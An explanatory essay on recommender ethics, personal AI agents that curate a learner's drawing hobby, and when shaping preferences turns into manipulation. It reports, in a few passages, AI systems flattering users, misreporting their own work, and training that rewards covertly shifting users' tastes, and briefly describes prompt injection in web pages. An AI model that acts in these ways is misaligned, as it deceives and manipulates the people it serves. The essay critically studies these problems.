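Any of these scores could give some people's tastes authority over everyone else's. Becoming an experienced judge takes years of practice, which favours people with money and free time, and judges often learn their standards from earlier judges. Critics and museums long ranked quilting and embroidery below painting, and the women who did most of the quilting and embroidery had little say. A model trained on such verdicts could apply them in recommendations to millions of people, and precise scores would make the prejudice look objective. Wolf admits that her examples reflect her "bourgeois American values".

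Paternalism would be a problem even if the judges were right that drawing is worth more than gossip. Suppose Joan has just finished a ten-hour shift and wants to laugh about a singer with her sister. How she spends her evening is up to her, and nobody asked the platform to improve her. She can't argue with a hidden weight in a ranking formula as she could with a friend who told her she was wasting her time. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) similarly objects that recommenders built for social good reflect their designers' idea of what is good. It proposes that users and creators set the goals through democratic processes, as full co-designers.

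Pluralists can accept much of this without giving up on worth. Wolf's answer to "Who's to say?" is "no one in particular". She thinks people judge better when they pool their experience, have to justify their views and learn about other ways of life. She imagines Bob Dylan's mother thinking he was wasting his time with his guitar. His mother would have been wrong, which is possible only if there was something to be wrong about. Likewise, saying that the critics who dismissed quilts undervalued quilting is a judgement of worth.

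A pluralist platform could publish several scores and label each with the group it came from, such as quilters, art teachers or people who took up drawing after retiring. Joan could choose which scores to consult, or ignore them all. The platform could use the scores only when she asked for a new pursuit, without changing the gossip it shows her. It could also recommend any pursuit above a low minimum score instead of ranking them all, consistent with Wolf's warning against placing lives on a scale of meaningfulness. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* would add that people must be able to refuse, leave, revise their aims and help govern the system.

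These measures address the charge of paternalism better than the charge of elitism. Somebody still has to decide which groups get a score, and many users will keep the platform's default. If that default is the score users choose most often, the platform is ranking by popularity again.

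## Personal AI agents that curate a person's projects

A person who doesn't want a platform to set that default could have her own software choose what she sees. The software would be an *agent*, a language model that can use other programs to carry out a task in several steps. Joan would tell it what she is trying to do, and it would search video sites, forums and library listings for material that might help. Platforms would still host the material but would no longer rank it for her.

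Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) make a detailed case for this proposal in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, which first appeared as "The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation". They criticise today's recommenders for mass surveillance, concentrating power in a few companies, relying too narrowly on behaviour, and weakening people's deliberate control over their attention. Much of this comes from how recommenders learn. An ordinary recommender's data about a drawing lesson is mainly a record of who watched it, so it has to track huge numbers of people, and the company with the most users gets the best data. A language model can examine the lesson itself and compare it with what Joan says she wants, so someone other than the platform could run it.

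Lazar and colleagues add that users or regulators could forbid the collection of behavioural data without making the rankings worse. That claim seems too strong. A transcript shows what a lesson covers, but not whether the beginners who followed it were still drawing a month later. An agent with no data about other learners would have to rely on reviews or teachers' advice.

### The parts of an agent

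The design in that paper has four parts: a description of the user's preferences that she can inspect and correct, a record of what she has seen recently, a way of finding candidates, and a reasoning step that ranks them. An agent that supported a hobby would also need data on when she is free and regular checks on whether her aims have changed.

The description could begin with an interview. The interview in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* asks what a feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and finally what makes a post useful or harmful. An agent could also infer things that Joan wouldn't think to mention. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes agents that look for the motives behind people's behaviour. For example, if an agent noticed that someone often compares herself with her peers, it could lower the ranking of posts that boast about achievements. Such a guess could be wrong or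 unwelcome, so the agent should show it to Joan before acting on it. In *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, Liu and Wang (2026) argue that people should be able to inspect and revise their profiles and move them between services.

Finding candidates is harder, because platforms have little reason to help. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) calls these agents "Attention Guardians" and predicts that the major platforms will restrict them. It describes open networks such as Mastodon as more promising. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) works without the platform's help by using the recommendations the platform already shows. When a user opens an item's page, the agent reads the names of the ten related items listed there. It picks the one most likely to lead to what the user asked for, opens that page in the background, and adds the ten items recommended there to its pool. After eight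 rounds, it chooses a final ten from up to 90 names. If Joan opened a time-lapse of a portrait, the agent might open the one tutorial on the list, since that tutorial's page would probably link to others.

The agent should also be able to explain its choices. Joan could ask why it picked a lesson and then correct the preference behind the choice. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's stated reasoning doesn't perfectly match the process that produced its answer. An explanation is therefore more useful if it cites something she can check, such as a line in her own description or a drawing she has shared.

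### One week with a drawing agent

Suppose it is late February and Joan has been drawing since January. Her description reads: "I want to find out what people get from drawing. I have two evenings a week for it, and dull exercises are fine. Leave my gossip alone, and don't buy anything." The agent can read her calendar and any photographs of drawings she shares, but not her email.

| Day | What the agent does | What Joan does |
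|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Shows her the description and asks if it still holds | Keeps it for another week |
| Tuesday | Offers one ten-minute lesson on shadows, with nothing queued after it | Watches half, draws for 40 minutes and shares a photograph |
| Wednesday | Nothing | Watches gossip clips and phones her sister |
| Thursday | Sees a late shift in her calendar and asks whether to move the session | Moves it to Saturday |
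| Saturday | Offers another shadow exercise or a free class at the library | Chooses the class and draws a live model |
| Sunday | Asks what she would repeat and what she would drop | Says she liked drawing people and adds this to the description |

On Tuesday the agent started with 60 lessons. It dropped 35 that needed materials Joan doesn't own and 15 that were too long for the evening, which left 10. It chose the lesson on shadows because all three visible faces of the cubes in her last photograph were the same grey, which Joan could check by looking at the page.

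The second Sunday is the most important part of the week because Joan's answer gives the agent a better idea of what to look for next. Judging only by the half-watched lesson and the cancelled Thursday, the agent might have concluded that she was losing interest, and following the original description would have led it to send more cubes. Still, a single enjoyable class isn't enough evidence to abandon the exercises.

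### Tests of user-side agents

Sato tested AgentRecommender on a simulated platform with existing data about films, music and household products, using 100 users from each dataset. The percentages in the table are the share of lists that met the request exactly.

| Request for a list of ten | Platform's list | AgentRecommender |
|---|---|---|
| Five films from before 1990 and five later ones | 0% | 68% |
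| As many film genres as possible | 5.5 genres | 8.9 genres |
| As many music genres as possible | 2.5 genres | 4.3 genres |
| Five cheaper and five dearer household products | 16% | 64% |

An earlier agent, *iAgent* (2025), scored the same as the platform on all four requests because it only reorders items the platform has already chosen. The comparison shows that a personal agent needs its own way of finding material.

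The results measure whether each list had the right mix, but not whether anyone would have wanted the items. Sato suggests telling the agent to stay close to the original item, but the reported scores don't show how well that works. The agent also had trouble with prices, which are hard to guess from a product's name. Its success rate on that task levelled off at about 60% even when it could open more pages. The difficulty of a drawing lesson may be equally hard to judge from its title.

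Live trials have mostly covered feeds rather than hobbies. *Bonsai* turns a written description into a list of sources and rules for what to include, then scores each post against the description. Some users enjoyed the extra effort, while others struggled with it. Lazar and colleagues concede there is "no easy solution" to this burden. A five-minute review on Sundays is one compromise, but none of these trials lasted long enough to show whether people would keep doing it.

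### Products that come close

Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* describes the company's ambition in terms close to Callard's, promising technology that will help people "grow to become the person you aspire to be". In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the United States. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Muse can draw up a year-long exercise plan, coordinate a person's time and then advance the work by itself. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it can also turn a saved recipe video into a shopping list and make unprompted suggestions.

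OpenAI introduced its own agents, dots, the same month and extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers in December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they learn what matters to a person and help before she asks. Its everyday examples are mostly about money and logistics, such as noticing an unexpected rise in an internet bill or watching for suitable apartments. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports similar tasks from a short trial by the journalist Casey Newton, whose dot declined an invitation that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and helped with an insurance form. Newton was impressed, but these tasks have a clear end, whereas Joan is still finding out what she wants from drawing.

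People can already set up parts of Joan's week themselves. ChatGPT can check an Apple calendar even on its free plan (Mangalam, 2026, *ChatGPT finally gets the iCloud Mail and Calendar plugins*). Free users can also schedule three recurring tasks (OpenAI, *ChatGPT — Release Notes*), one of which could be a Sunday review. The designer Andy Matuschak described an earlier app called Dot, unrelated to OpenAI's dots, that sent people questions about advancing their interests and could take them through a weekly review.

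Other tools focus on the feed itself. *Bluesky's Attie AI Now Lets Anyone Build Games and Sites* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Attie builds a Bluesky feed from a plain description. AT Protocol's *MySky* describes a Bluesky feed whose settings panel shows the whole ranking process. Joan's agent would have to combine such open ranking with the planning that Muse and dots offer.

### How a personal agent could fail her

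An agent trained on Joan's ratings could learn to flatter her, praising her flat cubes because praise gets a good rating. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Joan could guard against flattery by asking the agent to compare this week's page with January's, or by showing both pages to a teacher.

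Agents can also misreport their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its GPT-6.1 Astra model partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. If Joan's agent says it considered 60 lessons, she needs a log of the pages it opened to check that. Muse keeps a record of its actions, which would help if she read it.

Zuckerberg has said Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, and he expects it to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). If the cut were 3%, a $300 online drawing course would earn Meta $9, and a free library class would earn it nothing. This gives Meta a reason to let Muse favour paid courses, though it doesn't show that Muse does. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Lazar, Kapoor and Kolt, 2025) warns that platform-controlled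 agents could intensify surveillance and make it harder for users to leave.

Sellers could still try to influence an independent agent. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) describes a market in which a person's agent asks several platforms for candidates and ranks the candidates itself. Each platform sends an explanation with its items, and would naturally write the one most likely to persuade the agent. A dishonest site could go further with *prompt injection*, hiding instructions to the agent in a page's text. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that no current language model is immune to this.

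Joan may lose privacy because the agent can know much more about her than a feed does, even though it avoids collecting everyone's clicks. Her calendar shows when she works, and her description may explain why she took up drawing. Muse keeps each user's data on a separate virtual computer and asks before taking any consequential action. Meta also says that conversations stay out of its advertising systems. Constantin points out that this promise is only a policy until Meta releases a planned version whose contents the company can't see.

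Joan may not be able to see everything in her profile either. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that OpenAI admits users can't view the whole profile. That undermines the main safeguard Lazar and colleagues propose, since Joan couldn't correct errors in the hidden part.

OpenAI has found that ChatGPT's saved memories tend to become wrong or irrelevant over time. If Joan, who is learning to draw, described her aims in January, an agent might still be giving her cubes to draw in June, when she wants to draw figures. OpenAI's remedy is a background process that updates the memory from past conversations, but this could end Joan's exercises too early after a few complaints about dull evenings. It would be better for the agent to suggest changes for Joan to accept or reject, and to date each aim so that old ones come up for review.

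Fidji Simo of OpenAI told VentureBeat that assistants should help people reach their goals "without waiting for you to prompt them". That is welcome when the task is getting a refund. But if the agent always picks Joan's exercises, finds her mistakes and decides when she is ready to draw faces, she gets little practice at judging drawings. *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* (2024) argues more broadly that relying on recommenders may change people as moral agents. Neither that paper nor the tests of agents measure how much judgement people lose.

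An agent could hand over more decisions to a learner as she improves. It might choose one lesson in January and by June offer three, asking her which would help most and why. Developers could check for dependence by switching the agent off for a month and seeing whether people still chose suitable exercises.

Joan might also miss things she would never have asked for. Lazar and colleagues consider the objection that social media lets people form tastes by seeing what others like, and that private agents would make this harder. They think designers can solve this problem. The objection applies to Joan because her interest began with a friend's sketchbook, which an agent that searched only for her stated aims would have had no reason to show her.

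### If paid work came to an end

Joan fits drawing into two evenings because her job takes up much of the week. If machines did all paid work, projects like hers could fill most people's days, and an agent that helped choose them would have far more influence. Joan could then spend a whole season on a bad suggestion that would now take up only an evening.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life purpose if people developed superintelligent AI safely and governed it well. He treats this scenario as a hypothetical and doesn't forecast when it will happen. Chace, reviewing the book, doubts that it will happen, because solving one problem has always revealed several more. Bostrom's arguments about purpose could be sound even if Chace is right.

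*Shallow redundancy* is one of two conditions Bostrom distinguishes. Nobody needs a job, but people still have practical reasons to do many things for themselves. He thinks a culture that taught people to use leisure well could largely solve the problem of purpose in this condition. An agent there would do much the same work as Joan's does now, but for people with more free time and perhaps no project in mind.

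In *deep redundancy* even those practical reasons disappear. For example, tiny machines could keep people fit without exercise. If technology could also install drawing skill directly in Joan's brain, she would no longer need to practise to draw well. One of Bostrom's answers is *artificial purpose*, which people create by adopting a goal that requires their own effort. Joan could decide to learn by practising, much as a chess player agrees not to consult a computer. Her agent would then have to withhold help that would otherwise be useful. Other people can also supply a purpose. If Joan's sister wanted a portrait drawn by Joan, a better one by a machine wouldn't do, so the agent could reasonably remind Joan of the request but could not fulfil it itself.

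In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher, a philosopher who works on technology and law, argues that people should welcome the end of paid work because paid work is bad for many of them and getting worse. But he worries that automating the rest of life could disconnect what people do from what happens in the world, and weaken their attention, understanding and autonomy. A personal agent is this second kind of automation, so his argument gives Joan a reason to limit what hers does even if it is honest, private and accurate.

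Danaher prefers a future in which people stop competing with machines to be useful and devote themselves to games, in a broad sense that allows for real skill. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Drawing by hand when a machine could make the picture fits that definition, but so does rolling a stone up a hill for pleasure. Someone who shares Wolf's doubts about Sisyphus would want the agent to consider whether a project is worthwhile as well as how difficult it is.

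Danaher also wants people to be able to choose among many ways of living. That is a reason for agents to use the portable profile Liu and Wang propose, so that Joan could take her drawings and notes to a different agent or community. It also suggests that the agent should describe the available games and arrange a trial of each, but let Joan decide which to play, since that would be one of the most important choices left in a life made up of games.

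## When shaping preferences becomes manipulation

An agent that leaves every decision to Joan still affects what she comes to like, because it picks the lessons she decides about. Feeds do this to far more people. The algorithmic feed in the seven-week trial on X shifted users' political opinions, and *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) cites research in which the ratings displayed for recommended products affected people's own preferences when they used the products. Evidence of lasting changes in taste is weaker, as the music trials showed. But if a feed can change what Joan values, somebody has to say which changes help her and which manipulate her.

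### How a feed could move a taste

Clicking can strengthen a taste as well as reveal it, and *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes how a recommender that steers clicks could start a runaway loop. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, put such a loop into a formula. One list of numbers describes a person's taste and another describes each item, with the squares in each list adding up to 1. Multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the products gives her liking for the item, from −1 to 1. After she sees the item, her taste becomes

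new taste = taste + step × liking × item

rescaled so that its squares again add up to 1. The step represents how impressionable she is.

Suppose the first number stands for gossip and the second for drawing, and Joan's taste is (0.8, 0.6). A pure drawing video is (0, 1), so her liking for it is 0.6. With a step of 0.5, the formula adds 0.3 to her second number, which gives (0.8, 0.9), or about (0.66, 0.75) after rescaling. One video has made drawing her stronger interest, and after five videos, her liking for them would be 0.98. A smaller, more realistic step would cause the same shift more slowly.

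The formula also moves Joan's taste away from videos she dislikes. If her number for drawing were −0.6, the same video would push it down to −0.75, so she could never acquire a taste for drawing by watching it. But she could acquire one from a video that combines drawing with gossip, such as one of an artist sketching a singer, which might be (0.8, 0.6). Joan's liking for it would be 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so her taste would move toward it, and by the fourth viewing her number for drawing would be just above zero. The Delft researchers built similar gradual paths for music. A platform could use the same method to lead someone from fitness videos to a quack's supplements.

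In this model, a platform can please people while knowing almost nothing about them. Dean and Morgenstern prove that it can pick any item a person likes even slightly and keep recommending it, because her taste will converge on it. If the platform has fewer items than users, some people who began with different tastes will end up with the same taste.

Dean and Morgenstern therefore ask how a platform could avoid shifting its users' tastes. Their algorithm picks at random from several items, with probabilities that make their pulls cancel out. If it showed Joan only the item closest to her taste, her taste would drift toward that item. For a taste of (0.8, 0.6), it could show her, with equal probability, either a pure gossip clip, (1, 0), or a video that is mostly about drawing, (0.28, 0.96). Joan likes both at 0.8, so they pull her taste equally hard in opposite directions, and it settles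 close to where it began.

The guarantee requires a suitable range of items and a person who becomes less impressionable over time. If she stayed equally impressionable, each new video would keep shifting her taste. The platform must also know her original taste, which it can learn only by showing her things that alter it. Dean and Morgenstern show that varied recommendations can in principle reveal her original taste, but they leave the case of imprecise ratings to future work.

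### Why long-term training rewards changing people

Some platforms use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a long period. Some tastes are easier to satisfy, perhaps because the catalogue has more items that suit them or because people with those tastes behave more predictably. A system trained this way can collect more reward by moving users toward those tastes, even if nobody at the company intends it.

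Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They scored the items each user chose by three sets of tastes: the user's tastes at the time, her initial tastes, and the tastes she would have developed from random recommendations. They call the change in tastes under random recommendations "natural".

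| Training | Score by tastes at the time | By original tastes | By "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term training produced the most engagement, but the items it recommended had slightly negative value by the users' original preferences. For the last row, Carroll and colleagues rewarded the system for doing well by all three standards. A company could do the same before launching a new recommender by training a model on people's past choices, using it to predict how their tastes would shift under the new system, and penalising shifts that take those tastes far from the original or "natural" ones.

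The penalty cut engagement by about 30% compared with long-term training without it, which is more than the "slight expense" the paper describes. The two columns on the right also make the penalised system look better than it should, because it was trained on those measures. The simulation included tastes that were easier to satisfy, so it shows that training can create this incentive but not how strongly real platforms act on it.

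Random recommendations are a doubtful standard for what is natural, since a random feed from a catalogue that is nine-tenths gossip would be mostly gossip. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) raises the more basic objection that some users like how a recommender has changed them, and the penalty does not account for this.

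### The endorsement dilemma

Asking people whether they like a change in their preferences does not always settle whether it was manipulation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows this with its main example, in which a system can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. At first, Bob gives 10 points to each round in which the system leaves him alone and −100 to each round of conspiracy theories. Once converted, he gives each round of conspiracy theories 100. The totals over three rounds therefore depend on whether they use his original or his new scores.

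| Whose judgement counts | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

Adding up Bob's ratings at each moment is roughly what long-term engagement training does. The total favours leaving him alone over two rounds, by 20 points to 0, but favours converting him over three or more. Bob's own answer afterwards favours converting him even after a single round.

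Carroll and colleagues then give a different example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and a fitness app can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants the app to nudge her the next time she is tired. Most people would want to protect Bob, and many would want to nudge Diana. But a formula that considers only people's ratings and how those ratings change has to treat the two cases alike, along with the case of Joan's cubes, which would fit the same table.

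Anyone who wants a recommender to cultivate taste therefore faces a dilemma. Banning all changes to preferences would protect Bob, but it would also rule out Diana's nudge and Joan's drawing course. The course would be allowed if the test were whether people endorse the change afterwards, but so would successful indoctrination.

Serving only a person's original preferences isn't safe either. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will reinforce that belief and pull him back if he begins to doubt. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him at it even after he came to hate a poet's life.

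Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective permits only what every version of the person would find at least as good as having no system. It would allow a lesson that Joan welcomes in both January and April, but it allows nothing for Bob and Diana. Having the system optimize only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and the loss of trust comes later.

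### What makes an influence manipulative

Definitions of manipulation focus on how a change comes about, which Bob's and Diana's numbers leave out. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it. Persuasion offers people reasons to weigh and coercion takes away their options, but both happen in the open. By this definition, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, but placing the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it is meant to work without customers noticing.

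Susser and colleagues argue that good results don't remove the harm of manipulation. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappears. He would be happy, but he might be confused and suspicious about the cause. If a platform secretly got Joan to draw every evening, she would have a hobby but wouldn't understand why she had it. Susser and colleagues accept that a benefit can occasionally outweigh this harm, for instance when manipulation is the only way to save a life.

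The definition fits feeds imperfectly because it requires intention, and long-term training can change users without anyone planning it. Openness may not prevent manipulation, since Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and how it works. For example, a streak counter is in plain view, but it could keep Joan opening an app she would rather quit.

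Susser and colleagues think manipulation always damages autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own decisions for her own reasons. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so only experiments can show whether a technology reduces autonomy. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, suggests an existing questionnaire that such experiments could use. It covers how well people's actions fit their values, how much interest they take in their own experience, and how easily others control them. A platform could compare the answers of people using two different feeds. But someone whose values had been changed by a feed might still report that his actions fit his values perfectly.

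*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) explains that philosophers who define autonomy by endorsement have the same difficulty. On these views, which include Frankfurt's, a person is autonomous when she acts on motives she recognises as her own, but she can recognise a motive as her own even if someone else implanted it. Rival views also require her to respond to good reasons, which would count against Bob's autonomy if no evidence could change his mind. But their defenders struggle to say, without being arbitrary, which causes of a belief destroy autonomy and which are ordinary parts of life.

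Bonicalzi and colleagues treat both views as capturing something important, and some philosophers combine them. Joan would pass a combined test if, on reflection, she endorsed drawing and could still give it up if she had a good reason to.

### Proposed safeguards

Ashton and Franklin want recommenders to learn people's meta-preferences, including how they would like their tastes to change. One of the two, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. People also care how their tastes change. Joan may want to grow fond of drawing through practice, but not because a feed frightened her about wasting her life. Meta-preferences could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's if Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist and Diana wishes she liked exercise. They also tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant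 may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change the meta-preference first and the preference afterwards. For example, a month of videos about wasted lives might well make Joan wish she wanted a hobby.

Asking for consent beforehand would make manipulation harder. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content so that they can avoid it. To ask for Joan's consent to a drawing course, though, a platform would have to know how the course changes people, and hardly any of the research on hobbies would show that. Joan also can't fully understand in January what she is agreeing to value, which is Callard's point about aspiration. Consent for six weeks is better than open-ended consent because Joan can reconsider once she knows more.

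The platform should also give reasons that Joan can inspect. One way to test an influence is to ask whether it would still work if she knew the reason for it. She might well keep working at the cubes if the platform told her, "Practised artists recommend this exercise, though many beginners find it dull," but a recommendation would not work if it came with the explanation, "We show you this at eleven because you are too tired to resist." The disclosed reason has to be the real one, which engineers may not know when a system has learned by trial and error.

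Reversibility can mean that the course ends on the agreed date, that Joan can delete what the platform has inferred about her, and that her gossip is still where she left it. It can't mean restoring her January tastes, because someone who has learned to see shadows can't stop seeing them. And a way out protects only people who still want to leave, which Bob wouldn't once he had been converted.

Limits on who profits don't depend on the user's judgement, which is an advantage if the system has already changed that judgement. A drawing teacher may fairly charge a fee, but a company that earns more the more Joan changes has a reason to change her whether or not it's good for her. One solution is to let Joan choose the goal and bar anyone with a stake in her purchases from choosing the lessons. Auditors could check payments more easily than motives. These limits wouldn't stop someone who indoctrinates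 people out of sincere conviction, without being paid.

### One drawing lesson shown in four ways

A ten-minute lesson on shading cubes could reach Joan in four ways. She might have asked a platform for six weeks of help with drawing. A feed trained on survey answers might show it unasked, because a model predicts that she would call it worth her time. A seller of art supplies might pay to place it in her feed without an ad label, on evenings when her behaviour suggests she is lonely. Or a state with high unemployment might quietly have platforms promote hobbies to keep citizens too busy to protest.

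| Test | On request | Survey-trained feed | Seller | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does she want her tastes to change this way? | Yes | Unknown | Nobody asks | Nobody asks |
| Did she agree beforehand? | Yes, for six weeks | Only to the feed in general | No | No |
| Can she inspect the real reason? | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Can she back out? | Yes | If "show less" works | Yes, but she may have bought the pencils | Only if the state lets other content through |
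| Who gains besides Joan? | The platform, a little | The platform | The seller | The government |

The lesson Joan requested passes all five tests, provided that the platform stops after six weeks.

The survey-trained feed doesn't manipulate Joan by showing her one lesson she can skip. The danger would come from training a system to maximise her survey answers over many months, because it could gain by turning her into someone who gives high marks easily. Engagement training can gain in a similar way, by making her attention easier to hold. Replacing engagement with surveys doesn't remove the incentive to change the user. Meta's survey model for Reels limits this risk because it predicts the answer about one video at a time.

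The seller manipulates Joan under Susser and colleagues' definition, even if she learns to draw and is glad she did. Their example is a psychiatrist who advertises to people thought to be depressed, at the times of day when they feel worst. If the seller labelled the lesson as an advertisement and stopped timing it for evenings when Joan is lonely, it would be ordinary marketing.

The state's campaign is the most troubling of the four, even though it may make Joan happy and nobody has to profit from it. The state couldn't achieve its real purpose if it disclosed it, and any absorbing pastime would serve that purpose as well as drawing. This suggests also asking whether the people behind an influence would stop if it turned out to be bad for her. A decent teacher would, but this state would switch to another pastime, such as chess or more gossip. A government can promote drawing legitimately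 by offering free classes and saying openly why it is paying for them.

In all four cases, Joan might rate the lesson 40 in January and 85 in April. A platform that recorded only her ratings couldn't tell the cases apart, just as it couldn't tell Bob from Diana.

### Does cultivation only relocate manipulation?

A sceptic could accept every safeguard and still think that cultivating preferences makes manipulation harder to see. An engagement feed exploits Joan's impulses, but she can still despise it the next morning. A feed that cultivates her taste changes the values by which she would judge it, so if it goes wrong, she no longer has the values that would have led her to complain. The safeguards also rely on Joan's judgment, which earlier feeds have already influenced. Her wish to draw may come from years of watching videos of sunlit studios. The platform also words the request for consent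 and chooses which reasons she can inspect.

Better intentions may not do much to prevent manipulation. In *Beyond Algorethics*, Machidon (2025) argues that building ethical principles into recommenders is necessary but not enough, partly because these systems reduce people to what they can measure. Scale also makes mistakes worse, because a large platform that promotes a narrow idea of good drawing could shape tastes so widely that few people would be left to object.

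The best reply is that Joan never had uninfluenced preferences to protect. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, even showing people the closest match to their taste changes it, and keeping their taste unchanged requires a carefully balanced mix of recommendations. Bonicalzi and colleagues call it naive to think the self is insulated from outside influence, since psychological research shows how much people's decisions depend on their surroundings. A platform that doesn't try to cultivate tastes will still shape them, in whatever direction its ranking rewards.

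Parents, teachers and cults all shape people's values, and we distinguish them by whether they hide their methods, tolerate disagreement and let people leave. Joan's wish to draw may have come from a feed, but she can examine it and drop it, as she could a wish she picked up from her mother. Cultivation is an improvement if it moves the choice of goal from the platform to Joan.

This reply justifies a course that Joan requests, understands and can end. It is a much weaker justification for a feed whose designers choose drawing for her because they think it is worth more than gossip. It also doesn't fully answer the worry about the Joan who would have complained. A platform could reduce that risk by asking her in January what she hopes for and what she would regret, then showing her the answers in April. It should also ask people who quit what they think of the course, because it has probably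 changed their judgement less than the judgement of those who stayed.
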